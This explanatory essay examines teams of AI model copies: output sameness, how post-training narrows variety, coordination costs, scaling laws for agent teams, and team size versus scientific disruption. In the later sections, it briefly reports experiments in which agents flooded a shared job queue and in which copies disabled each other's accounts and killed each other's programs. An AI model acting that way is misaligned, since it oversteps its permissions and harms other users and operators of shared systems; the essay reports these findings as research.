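# Team size, cognitive diversity and the limits of running many copies of one AI model

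## Copies of a model, teams and kinds of diversity

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. Most people know these models as chat assistants, with one person talking to one model. By 2026 AI developers were also running teams of dozens or even thousands of copies of one model to write software, prove theorems or check each other's work. Psychologists, economists and philosophers of science have long studied how large teams succeed and fail, but their findings concern people, who differ in schooling, memory and temperament. Copies of one model differ far less, so it is an open question how much a team of copies gains from its size and how much it loses because its members are nearly identical.

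### What a copy is

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. A company that wants a second worker starts another session with the same weights rather than training a second model. Each running session is a copy, or instance, of the model. An agent is a copy that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a forum it shares with other agents.

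Two copies with the same weights and the same input can write different things because each token (a word or a piece of one) is drawn at random. At each step, the weights turn the text so far into a score for every possible next token. The program converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token according to them, adds it to the text and starts again. The random draw is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random it is. A token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. If three candidate words have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent at a temperature of 1, they have probabilities of about 78, 20 and 2 per cent at 0.5. Close to zero, the program picks the most likely word almost every time. Raising the temperature makes the probabilities more equal, but the text soon stops making sense. Users cannot always change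 the temperature. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists it among the settings that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 ignores.

Larger differences between copies come from their context, which is everything they can currently read. A copy's context includes its prompt (the instruction it receives), any documents, the results its tools return and its own earlier output. Two copies with the same weights will produce very different text if one is told to look for flaws in a proof and the other to repair it, and they will differ even more if one of them also has a calculator.

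Without such differences, copies tend to do the same thing. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents, all running on one model, that started at the same time to build a computer game. Eighteen of them created a branch (a separate working version of the code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop where nobody had set a subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". These are selected examples, all from one company's models, so they show that copies can behave this way but not how often they do.

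In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, at a temperature of 1. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means the same. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8.

That number overstates how similar the answers are. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers with plainly different ideas still scored above 0.8, simply because both answered the same request. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so an effect remains. When Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, 80.5% compared time to a river, though time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. Language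 models concentrate heavily on certain answers, but neither team gave people the same task, so we don't know whether a crowd of people would do much better.

### How training narrows the range of answers

Some of this sameness comes from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict an enormous collection of text, so all its copies have learned from the same material. The resulting base model still produces fairly varied output. Developers then post-train it by showing it example answers and adjusting it with human ratings. Usually, people compare pairs of answers, a second program learns to predict their judgments, and further training makes answers with high predicted ratings more probable.

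Raters want good answers, but they also like familiar ones. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, examined 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The raters still tended to call the more typical text more helpful, where "typical" means that a base model gives it a higher probability. The consequence follows from the mathematics of the training method. Among answers of equal quality, the fully trained model gives each one a probability proportional to its base-model probability raised to the power γ, where

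γ = 1 + α/β.

Here α is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text, and β is how firmly training holds the model to its starting point. Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Any positive α makes γ larger than 1, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. If γ is 2, a joke that was three times as likely as an equally funny rival becomes nine times as likely.

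Training on ratings can also suppress minority opinions, because it can turn a slight majority preference among raters into a strong default. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained three models towards one side of various cultural disagreements, such as individual choice against loyalty to the group, and then prompted the models to answer from the other side. The models failed more often the longer they were trained, mostly because they could no longer identify which answer belonged to the other side. The training was deliberately one-sided, so the experiment does not measure how commercial models behave, but it suggests that a prompt may not be enough to make a model play devil's advocate.

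Models also lose variety in training that doesn't use human ratings. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published a snapshot after every stage of training. One version learned from worked solutions written by two other models, and it lost 62% of the base model's variety of meaning before any training on preferences began. The two finished versions had lost 62% and 66%. On school mathematics problems, 16 answers from a finished model amounted to about 1.3 different ones. Some of the loss is welcome, since wrong answers also count towards variety. Narrowing among correct answers made up 38% of the decline on one programming test and 83% on a test of following instructions.

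A small batch of training data can affect what every copy of a model writes. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced one stock pattern in machine-written fiction, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in the post-training data of one open model.

Researchers disagree about whether users can undo the narrowing. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that nothing done at the time of use is enough on its own. But the remedy they tested was switching off the model's written reasoning, which is an unlikely way to increase variety. Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers at once, each with its probability, and got 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety in creative writing. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a finding that may partly explain this. After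 post-training, a model can often state how answers ought to be spread, yet fails to spread its own answers that way when it gives them one at a time. This is a problem for a team of copies, because separate copies normally answer one at a time.

### Three things a group can do

Whether sameness hurts depends on what the group is for.

When a group divides labour, as when ten friends each carry some of the boxes in a house move, more people finish sooner until they get in each other's way. It does not matter if the friends all lift boxes in the same way, and it may even help. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a job of this kind at Anthropic, in which 1,000 agents running the same model rewrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. One lead agent split the work among 999 helpers, a shared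 database recorded who was doing what, and the team finished in 28.7 hours. An earlier effort by dozens of agents under a researcher had taken 11 days, but the larger team also had a newer model and 47 lemmas that the earlier effort had already proved.

A group can also search for something, in which case only one member needs to find it. When neighbours look for a lost dog, twenty who all walk to the same park are hardly better than two. Adding searchers helps only to the extent that they look in different places, so diversity matters a great deal here, though someone with a map can supply it by assigning streets. It helps a lot that the neighbours will recognise the dog when they see it, just as a mathematician with a proof checker can tell when a proof is correct.

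Combining judgements is harder. Visitors at a fair guess the number of sweets in a jar, and the organiser averages the guesses. Nobody can recognise the right number on sight, so the group can only rely on its guesses. If some visitors guess too high and others too low, the errors cancel and a bigger crowd does better. If the jar has a false bottom, everybody guesses too high, and adding another thousand visitors won't correct the error. Statisticians express the effect of shared errors as an effective number, the number of independent guessers who would do as well as the actual crowd.

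Most real projects mix these tasks. A research team, for example, divides up its experiments, searches for an explanation and judges whether the explanation is good.

### Kinds of diversity

Demographic diversity means that members differ in age, sex, nationality, class or similar traits. Informational diversity means that they know different facts. Cognitive diversity means that they differ in how they represent a problem, where they look for solutions and how they interpret evidence. These kinds of diversity often occur together, but not always. Two doctors from different continents may have learned from the same textbook, while two sisters, one a statistician and the other a historian, can see different problems in the same parish register.

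In the philosophical paper *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue for diverse teams of AI agents, using the discovery of DNA's structure as an example. Rosalind Franklin had X-ray data, and James Watson and Francis Crick combined it with theoretical tools different from hers to arrive at the double helix. The discovery needed differences in both information and ways of thinking.

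Demographic diversity has no literal meaning for copies of a model. A prompt can tell a copy to write as a retired nurse from Brazil, but that only adds a sentence to its context. Informational diversity is easy to create, since each copy can receive different documents, but the group may not use all the information its members hold. Anthropic had groups of four agents discuss and vote on a choice between two options, with the decisive facts scattered among the members. Groups running on the Mythos 5 model chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups on other models only 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

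Cognitive diversity is difficult to get from copies of one model, because habits of thought sit largely in the weights, which the copies share. A thousand scientists have had different teachers and remember different failures, and some of them dislike each other's theories. These differences can help a field correct a shared mistake. As Singer and Garzino Demo recount, most medical researchers once blamed stomach ulcers on acid, and an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few dissenters kept investigating, and in the 1980s they produced decisive evidence that bacteria were to blame. A thousand copies of one model, given the 1954 study and the same instructions, would probably weigh it in much the same way.

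The contrast is easy to overstate, because scientists also share textbooks, journals and funding sources, and human researchers nearly abandoned the bacterial theory. An operator can also duplicate an agent halfway through a project, with everything in its context, so that both copies know the project's whole history, which is impossible with a scientist.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI used a team of AI agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for moving fluids can break down even when the motion starts smoothly. The agents proved that the equations can break down. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once, all powered by an internal model, and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents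 sent each other 2.7 million messages. To encourage variety, OpenAI's staff told some groups to look for a proof that the equations never break down and others to look for a breakdown. They also urged the groups to try different approaches, and later used another AI tool to collect each group's best ideas and share them with the others.

Copies of a model can seem like an excellent workforce because they are cheap, don't tire and don't each need years of schooling. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini set 16 agents to write a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run. For $20,000, they produced 100,000 lines of code that could build the core of the Linux operating system. Few software firms could hire a team for that price. If one model can do a skilled person's work, the number of skilled workers depends mostly on how many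 computers somebody can pay for.

The opposite view is that a thousand copies of a model are no more diverse than a single worker. Anthropic warns that when one agent makes a bad decision, many others are likely to make it too. In one of its experiments, agents that shared a job queue all thought of flooding it with automatic requests. One run ended with 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the technology writer Naam (2026) accepts that more agents solve many problems faster, but doubts that they add much ability to solve harder ones, where the measured gains from extra agents shrink quickly.

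The fluid proof fits either view. It is an impressive result from a very large team of copies, but the model was also new and much stronger, OpenAI replaced it with a further trained version during the work, and people organised the search. Nearly 100 agents had settled a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours, and the larger team started from their solution. OpenAI reports no run in which 100 agents, or one, worked on Navier–Stokes with the same model and the same starting solution, so there is no way to tell how much the other 9,900 agents contributed.

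## Coordination costs as a team grows

### Brooks's law

In the 1960s, Fred Brooks managed the development of an operating system for IBM's mainframe computers. The project ran late even though IBM kept adding programmers. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Brooks drew a rule from the experience, now known as Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

Brooks gave three reasons why adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers have to learn about the project before they are useful, and teaching them takes time from people who would otherwise be writing code. Communication also increases, because a team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to keep each other informed. A team of 10 has 45 pairs and a team of 80 has 3,160, so a team eight times as large has about 70 times as many pairs. Finally, some tasks cannot be divided.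 Brooks's example was pregnancy, which takes nine months no matter how many women are assigned to it.

Copies of a model avoid much of the first cost, because an operator can start a new copy with everything an older one has in its context. The other two costs remain. A very large team can't work by having every member talk to every other member. The 10,000 agents that OpenAI ran on the Navier–Stokes problem formed about 50 million pairs and sent 2.7 million messages, or about one for every 18 pairs.

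Brooks called the law an "outrageous oversimplification". It concerns projects that are already late, and people who join early have time to make up for the work lost to training them. Managers can also reduce the number of channels by dividing the work well. If 80 people form eight groups of ten, and each group sends one representative to a central meeting, the number of pairs who need to talk drops from 3,160 to 388. This works only if the groups' tasks are separate. If two people in different groups are working on closely connected code, they have no easy way to find out.

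In a 1999 simulation, *Brooks' Law Revisited*, Hsia, Hsu and Kung found that adding people to a late project always raises its cost, but delays it only when enough of its tasks must be done in sequence. Evidence from real teams is more contested. Much of it comes from open-source projects, where anyone can see who changed the code and when. In *How Much Is the Whole Really More than the Sum of Its Parts?*, Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014) found that output grew faster than team size. In a typical project, it rose with the number of active developers to the power of 4/3, so a team twice as large produced 2.5 times as much. But in *From Aristotle to Ringelmann*, Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2016) studied 58 projects with more than 580,000 recorded changes and found that output per person fell as teams grew. The size of the fall was related to how quickly the network of people editing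 the same code expanded.

The two groups disagree partly because they counted team members differently. Sornette and colleagues counted developers who were active within a short period, while Scholtes and colleagues counted people who had contributed over a much longer one. The short period is a problem because a busy week has more active developers and more changes even if nobody has become more productive. The longer count seems a fairer measure of team size, and the results based on it support Brooks. But neither group could add developers at random, and a project that is going well attracts volunteers.

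### Work that cannot be shared

Computer engineers met the problem of indivisible work when they began to join many processors together. The standard formula, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the greatest possible speed-up S from s workers when a fraction p of the job can be shared:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a job takes one worker 100 hours, and 90 of those hours can be shared, so p is 0.9. A hundred workers finish the shared part in 0.9 hours, but the rest still takes one worker 10 hours. The whole job takes 10.9 hours, a speed-up of about 9.2. Even ten thousand workers can't reach a speed-up of 10. If only half the job can be shared, no team can finish it more than twice as fast as one worker.

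Amdahl's law leaves out the cost of communication. A later formula by Neil Gunther, the Universal Scalability Law, adds a cost for every pair of workers:

S = s / (1 + a(s − 1) + b·s(s − 1)),

where a is the fraction that cannot be shared and b is the cost per pair. With b at zero, this is Amdahl's law again. If a is 0.1 and b is only 0.001, the team is fastest with 30 workers, who finish about 6.3 times as fast as one. A hundred workers manage a speed-up of only 4.8. Past the thirtieth worker, in other words, Brooks's law holds, and each addition makes the job later.

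Both formulas apply to a job of fixed size. A company with more agents may instead choose a bigger job, in which the indivisible part is a smaller share. For this reason, the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with its many separate lemmas, suited 1,000 agents.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five agents. The agents had to write a library of mathematical functions, analyse simulated data or produce an image file. Each job had 20 subtasks. In the highly parallel version, 18 were independent. In the mixed version, ten formed a chain in which each needed the one before it, and in the highly serial version, 16 depended on one another. Each team ran on a single model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

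In the first experiment, the researchers assigned the work to each agent. Teams gained most on the parallel jobs, less on the mixed ones and almost nothing on the serial ones, as the law predicts. They also fell short of the law's upper limit. The median speed-up on parallel jobs was 2.19, compared with a limit of 1.8 for two agents and 3.6 for five. Teams running on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash accounted for most of the shortfall, while teams running on Claude were not significantly below the limit. On the serial jobs, teams used on average 5.8 times as many tokens as one agent and finished only 1.13 times as fast.

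The results were much worse when the agents chose their own tasks. The median speed-up across all the jobs fell from 1.36 with assigned tasks to 0.88, so the typical team was slower than a single agent. Agents edited the same file at the same time and silently erased each other's changes. They rewrote files that a teammate had already written, or started on a function before the functions it depended on had been written. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. The teams exchanged many more messages and spent more rounds talking without finishing anything. Larger teams used more tokens but were no faster.

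Choosing their own tasks did help the agents in one way, because they could take over a slow teammate's unfinished work. The typical gap between the slowest agent and the average one was 1.4 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds when the tasks were fixed.

The comparison probably makes assigned tasks look too good. Mieczkowski and colleagues designed the subtasks, so they knew in advance which ones depended on others. In most real projects somebody has to work that out, often while the project is under way, and this planning is itself hard to share. On the other hand, these jobs were small, and a few minutes spent agreeing on a plan would be a much smaller share of a week's work.

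### A team or one agent on the same budget

Besides saving time, a team of agents might succeed where one would fail. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with small teams that had the same total computing budget, across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. In some teams, the agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs. In others, they reported to a coordinator, discussed the work with each other, or did both.

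The table gives a single agent's average success rate across the models, and how much better or worse the best and worst team structures did.

| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
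| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The average change over all tasks and structures was −0.3%, but the results for finance and Minecraft were very different. To analyse a company, one agent could read the news and regulations, another the company's official filings and a third the reports on its operations, before a coordinator combined their findings. A single agent went through the same sources one after another and didn't get far with any of them. In Minecraft, making a wall out of blocks takes three steps: look up the recipe, move the blocks into place and craft the wall. A team split this into three jobs, with one agent researching the recipe, another checking an inventory that every agent could already see, and the third doing the only work that was needed. The messages between them used up budget that a single agent would have used for thinking.

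Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, because there is little left to gain. Their own results include exceptions. The best teams still gained a little on the office tasks, where single agents were well above 45%, and teams with a coordinator lost 19% on the command-line tasks, where single agents were well below it. The statistical model behind the rule accounts for about 37% of the variation in performance, although it correctly predicted the best structure for 87% of the cases not used to fit it. The contrast between finance and Minecraft is better evidence. The researchers scored the two tasks as almost equally complex, at 0.41 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the difference in results probably came from whether the steps depended on each other.

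Because the budget was fixed, each member of a team could take fewer steps than an agent working alone, so the 70% loss in Minecraft came from dividing one agent's budget among several. Companies that run more copies usually pay for more computing. The experiment is a good guide to whether they should spend that money on a team or on running one agent for longer, but it doesn't show that adding agents with their own budgets would make results worse.

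*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested Brooks's law more directly by measuring how many tokens agents used to build web applications. Tokens per agent fell until the team had about eight members and then rose, so beyond that point total token use grew faster than the team. Eight is not necessarily the best team size, though. Tokens per agent doesn't measure speed or quality, and it would fall at first simply because each agent has a smaller share of the work.

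### Eighty agents building a game

Anthropic tried larger teams on a project whose parts constantly affect each other. It gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual computer, and each group shared a forum and a code repository. Programmers who work this way edit their own copy of the code, then submit a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the shared version. If two pull requests conflict, someone has to reconcile them before both can be merged.

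Agents running on two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, coordinated poorly, and they got worse as the group grew. In the groups of 80, the Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and the Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but the agents left most of these requests unmerged. Their changes often conflicted, and they then abandoned the conflicting changes.

Agents on the newer models Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but only because they hardly worked together. The researchers calculated how much of each agent's files other agents had written. The typical agent on these models stayed in its own files, which contained very little of other agents' work, so other agents could not interfere with it. Agents on Sonnet 5, the most recent model in the comparison, were the only ones that both worked on shared files and merged most of their changes.

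Working only in one's own files is a reasonable way to avoid too many communication channels, and human programmers often divide code this way. It works well if the pieces fit together at the end. A game's map, combat and story have to match, so somebody needs to look at more than one of them.

None of the groups made a good game. The games ran at speeds people could not follow, had baffling controls and were very hard to learn. Anthropic attributes this to the models' poor taste. It reports no game made by a single agent for comparison, so it is unclear how much the lack of teamwork contributed.

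Instructions about how to organise made little difference. Some groups were only told to form teams, others got a list of the teams to form, and in a third version one agent was the chief executive and assigned the work. This is compatible with Mieczkowski and colleagues' finding that teams did much better with assigned tasks, because those researchers gave their agents a finished plan that took account of every dependency. A chief executive agent still has to come up with the plan.

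### The parallel penalty in research

Research has an extra problem that factories don't. Two factories that do the same thing make twice as many robots, but two laboratories that make the same discovery have produced little more than one would have. Economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect. They usually describe it by assuming that research output is proportional to

L^λ,

where L is the number of researchers and λ, which is normally between 0 and 1, measures how well their efforts add up. If λ is 1, nothing is lost and twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, output grows with the square root of the number of researchers. A hundred copies then produce ten times as much as one copy, and 10,000 copies produce 100 times as much.

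The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that λ is roughly 0.5 to 0.7 for teams of AI agents (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 475*). He found that using ten times as many agents is worth about as much as letting one agent use three to five times as many tokens. A team of four needed about twice as many tokens in total to do as well as one agent, but each member used only half as many, so the team could in theory finish in half the time. If the pattern continued up to 10,000 agents, they would be worth one agent working 80 to 625 times as long. Ord had hoped for a lower λ, because a severe penalty for adding agents would make it less likely that AI systems could rapidly speed up their own development.

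Ord compares many agents with a single agent that works for longer, but working longer doesn't always help. If one agent would still be stuck on a problem after 600 times as much work, then by this estimate 10,000 agents would also get stuck, though they would reach that point sooner. Naam similarly thinks that extra agents add speed more than ability. Naam adds that the gains on harder problems may stop altogether, and that forecasts of runaway AI progress assume far larger gains than experiments have found.

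Naam supports a broader point about diminishing returns by noting that token use per researcher at OpenAI grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose by only 60%. This is weak evidence about teams of agents because experiments need scarce chips as well as planning, and the extra tokens may have gone into writing code or planning better experiments. Naam also admits that there is less experimental data than one would like, and that whether teams of agents can make conceptual breakthroughs is a harder question. The economist Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog Noahpinion, finds the argument interesting but isn't sure how much it matters while models are improving so steadily.

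A formula with a constant λ may also overestimate the output of very large teams, because it has no upper limit. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling the number of researchers always doubles output, however many there already are. Trammell (2026) considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. AI research has similar delays, because some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more training runs at once but don't shorten each run.

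Trammell therefore expects a ceiling on how many researchers can be useful at any one time. Better tools can raise it. For example, an accurate simulator of the factory would let engineers test many changes at once. Whether automated research keeps accelerating depends on how fast such tools improve. If they improve at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the ceiling makes no difference. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates, but later. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary growth, automation could speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

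Experiments with small teams can't easily show which of the two models is right. With ten copies, a λ of 0.5 predicts 3.2 times the output of one copy, while Amdahl's law predicts 5.3 times if 90% of the work can be shared. At 81 copies, both predict 9 times. At 10,000 copies, the first predicts 100 times and the second just under 10. Anthropic's largest group of game builders had 80 agents, so even very careful measurements of such groups would be little help in predicting the output of a team of thousands.

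### Do copies pay less than people?

Copies of an AI model probably lose less to coordination than people do. Trammell notes that new copies can start with identical weights and contexts, and can share code and records of experiments without years of education. They presumably won't leave to found a competitor either. Trammell expects automating research to bring a large, one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work at once, but expects there to still be a limit.

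An essay on the web forum LessWrong, *we are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, goes further and argues that copies will probably collaborate better than humans because they have the same weights, so developers can give every copy the benefit of any extra training, and every copy can understand what another has written. One reader objected that training a model on one task slightly damages its performance on others, so nobody can train a million copies separately and then merge them into one model that is good at everything. The reader also said that some mornings they couldn't understand code they had written the night before.

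The second objection seems to deserve more weight than its joking tone suggests. Understanding a colleague's work takes both similar habits of thought and knowledge of what the colleague was trying to do. Two copies may start with the same context, but from then on they read different files and get different results, and each knows only what the other writes down about its work. Agents often leave out important facts even when discussing a decision directly. The agents that abandoned hundreds of conflicting changes to their game also had identical weights.

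Another possible advantage is that copies have no careers to protect and no reason to compete for credit. But an agent's goals depend heavily on its prompt. Anthropic put three copies of one model to work on the same Python program and told each to translate it into a different language. The copies didn't know about each other at first, and they soon concluded that somebody was deliberately obstructing them. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that kept finding and stopping the others' programs. Agents on Mythos 5 agreed on a truce in 98% of runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. These results show that identical weights don't guarantee cooperation, but they are weak evidence of how often copies would fight in ordinary work, because Anthropic designed the task to cause a conflict.

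Milder conflicts could become common as more people send their own agents to deal with each other. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of users who shared a resource, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four situations they tried, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some teams stalled as they grew. Naming a leader and stating clear priorities helped the agents share a budget. Stopping agents from ordering until they had read their messages helped with food orders. Copies inside one laboratory should have an easier time, because a developer who writes all the prompts for a team can avoid most clashes between users' wishes.

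Duplicated ideas are a more serious problem for research, since they are the main reason for the parallel penalty. People duplicate each other's work when they don't know what others are doing, but copies of a model can do so even when they have been in contact, because they tend to find the same ideas attractive. In one Anthropic experiment, over half of the agents picked one of the same two programming projects. Trammell, who is otherwise optimistic about coordinating copies, calls this a severe limitation. It could apply even to brilliant copies, since a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Trammell thinks further training could eventually make teams of copies more varied than human teams, because developers can alter a neural network much more freely than anyone can alter a brain.

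Whether these advantages outweigh the disadvantages probably depends on the work. Instant briefing is valuable and similar ideas do little harm when someone has already divided the job into separate pieces. But if the team still has to decide what to try, a thousand well-briefed copies may all try the same thing. Trammell suggests measuring this by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem and the same amount of time. One candidate is finding a more efficient way to train NanoGPT, a small language model often used in research experiments. The results would show at what size new agents begin mostly to repeat each other's work, and how much that number can rise with better coordination tools.

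## Team size and the kind of science produced

Human research teams have kept growing even though larger teams are harder to coordinate. Between 1955 and 2000, the average number of authors on a science or engineering paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5. Even in mathematics, where people rarely need a laboratory, the share of papers written by teams rose from 19% to 57%.

Papers by teams also collect more citations. In science and engineering, they received 1.7 times as many as single-author papers in 1955 and 2.1 times as many in 2000. By then they were also 6.3 times as likely to reach a thousand citations. Excluding self-citations, which large teams have more members to make, shrinks the advantage by only 5 to 10%.

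A citation shows that somebody found a paper worth mentioning, but not whether the paper opened a new line of research or refined an old one. Anyone hoping to get new ideas from thousands of copies of one AI model would want to know which kind of work large teams are good at.

### The disruption index

The researchers Funk and Owen-Smith proposed a way to tell the two apart in 2017. If a paper replaces earlier work, later researchers should cite the paper and stop citing its sources. If it builds on earlier work, they should cite both. For a paper F, the disruption index is

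DI = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R).

N_F is the number of later papers that cite F but none of its references, N_B is the number that cite both F and at least one of its references, and N_R is the number that cite at least one of the references but not F. The index runs from −1, when later papers always cite F together with its references, to 1, when they always cite F instead of its references.

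Suppose F has two references, P and Q. Of the later papers, four cite F alone, one cites F and P, two cite P alone and one cites Q alone. N_F is 4, N_B is 1 and N_R is 3, so the index is (4 − 1)/8, or 0.375. Most real papers score much closer to zero, because many more papers cite a paper's references than cite the paper itself.

Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, object that researchers cite each other for many reasons. A paper with only three citations can score 0.33 without being a breakthrough. When they ranked countries by the share of papers with a positive score, Iraq came first with 57.5% and Nigeria second with 56%, while China had 26.9%. They suggest that the index may partly reflect local referencing habits, such as citing national literature instead of internationally famous papers.

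### Small teams disrupt, large teams develop

In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) calculated the disruption index for more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. Software has no reference lists, so they counted a project as citing another if one of its main programmers had copied the other's code. In all three fields, disruption fell as teams grew. From teams of one to teams of fifty, it fell by 70 percentiles for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software.

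A tiny change in score can cause these large drops in percentile rank, because nearly all scores are close to zero and a small difference can move a paper past millions of others. An earlier version of the study, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), gives the change in the index itself. Each additional author lowered it by about 0.00027. At that rate, 49 more authors would lower it by about 0.013, on a scale 2 units long.

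The difference is easier to see among exceptional papers. A single author was as likely as a team of five to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% by disruptiveness.

Large teams may simply work on different kinds of problems. To check this, Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist in teams of different sizes, and about two thirds of the effect remained. It hardly shrank further when they also controlled for 100 variables describing each paper's topic. The pattern held in about 90% of disciplines. The main exceptions were fields such as engineering and computing, where researchers publish much of their work at conferences that the database didn't cover.

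For patents, disruption fell with team size when Wu and colleagues used the citations that applicants supplied, but rose when they used those that patent examiners added. They preferred the applicants' citations because examiners tend to list competing inventions rather than sources. That choice is sensible, but the opposite results show how much the finding depends on citation habits.

The researchers also found that small teams cited older and less popular work than large teams, which drew on recent successes. One possible reason is that large teams avoid risky ideas because they need a steady supply of grants and have more reputation to lose. Small teams with grants from major government agencies were no more disruptive than large teams. If this is because they had to deliver what their grant proposals promised, a team's size matters less than whom it answers to.

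### Longer reference lists

The index has a flaw that could produce the same pattern without any difference in ideas. Suppose F also cites a popular survey article. One of the four papers that cited F alone also cites the survey, and twelve other papers cite the survey but not F. N_F falls to 3, N_B rises to 2 and N_R rises to 15, so the index drops from 0.375 to 0.05 even though F is no less original.

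Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, found this effect in a journal that published short and long articles side by side. The long articles had 39% more references and scores closer to zero, and the extra references accounted for the whole difference in scores. Reference lists and teams have both grown over the decades. When Petersen and colleagues adjusted for the numbers of references and citations, larger teams came out slightly more disruptive, with a difference of 0.09 standard deviations between 2 and 25 authors.

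The earlier analysis covered only the citations each paper received in its first five years. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that small teams' papers often take longer to attract attention. They reproduced the positive result with the same adjustments, but it turned negative when they counted citations over ten years or more.

Both groups had to make many choices about data and methods, so Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, ran many equally defensible versions of the analysis. They found robust evidence that larger teams score lower on the index, but the effect was so small that they doubt it matters in practice. Anyone who accepts the index should probably also accept that small teams have an advantage, but one too small to justify organising a laboratory around it.

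### A new measure

Huang and Xie argued in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (October 2026) that even this small advantage comes from the flaw in the index. In 47 million papers, the index fell steeply as reference lists grew to about 30 entries, then stayed near zero. When they shuffled the citations at random, which destroyed any real information about disruption, about 85% of the fall remained.

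Larger teams generally cite more references, so Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from papers with several authors until their reference lists were as long as those of single-author papers, then recalculated the index. Larger teams now scored higher, regardless of how many years of citations the researchers counted.

They also proposed a new measure, which applies the formula to one reference at a time and averages the results. In the invented example, four papers cite F but not P, one cites both and two cite P but not F, so the score for P is 3/7, or 0.43. The score for Q is 5/6, or 0.83, so the average is 0.63. The table shows what happens to both measures when F's authors add a third reference.

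| References in F | Disruption index | One-reference measure |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 0.375 | 0.63 |
| P, Q and a popular survey | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| P, Q and a paper nobody else cites | 0.375 | 0.75 |

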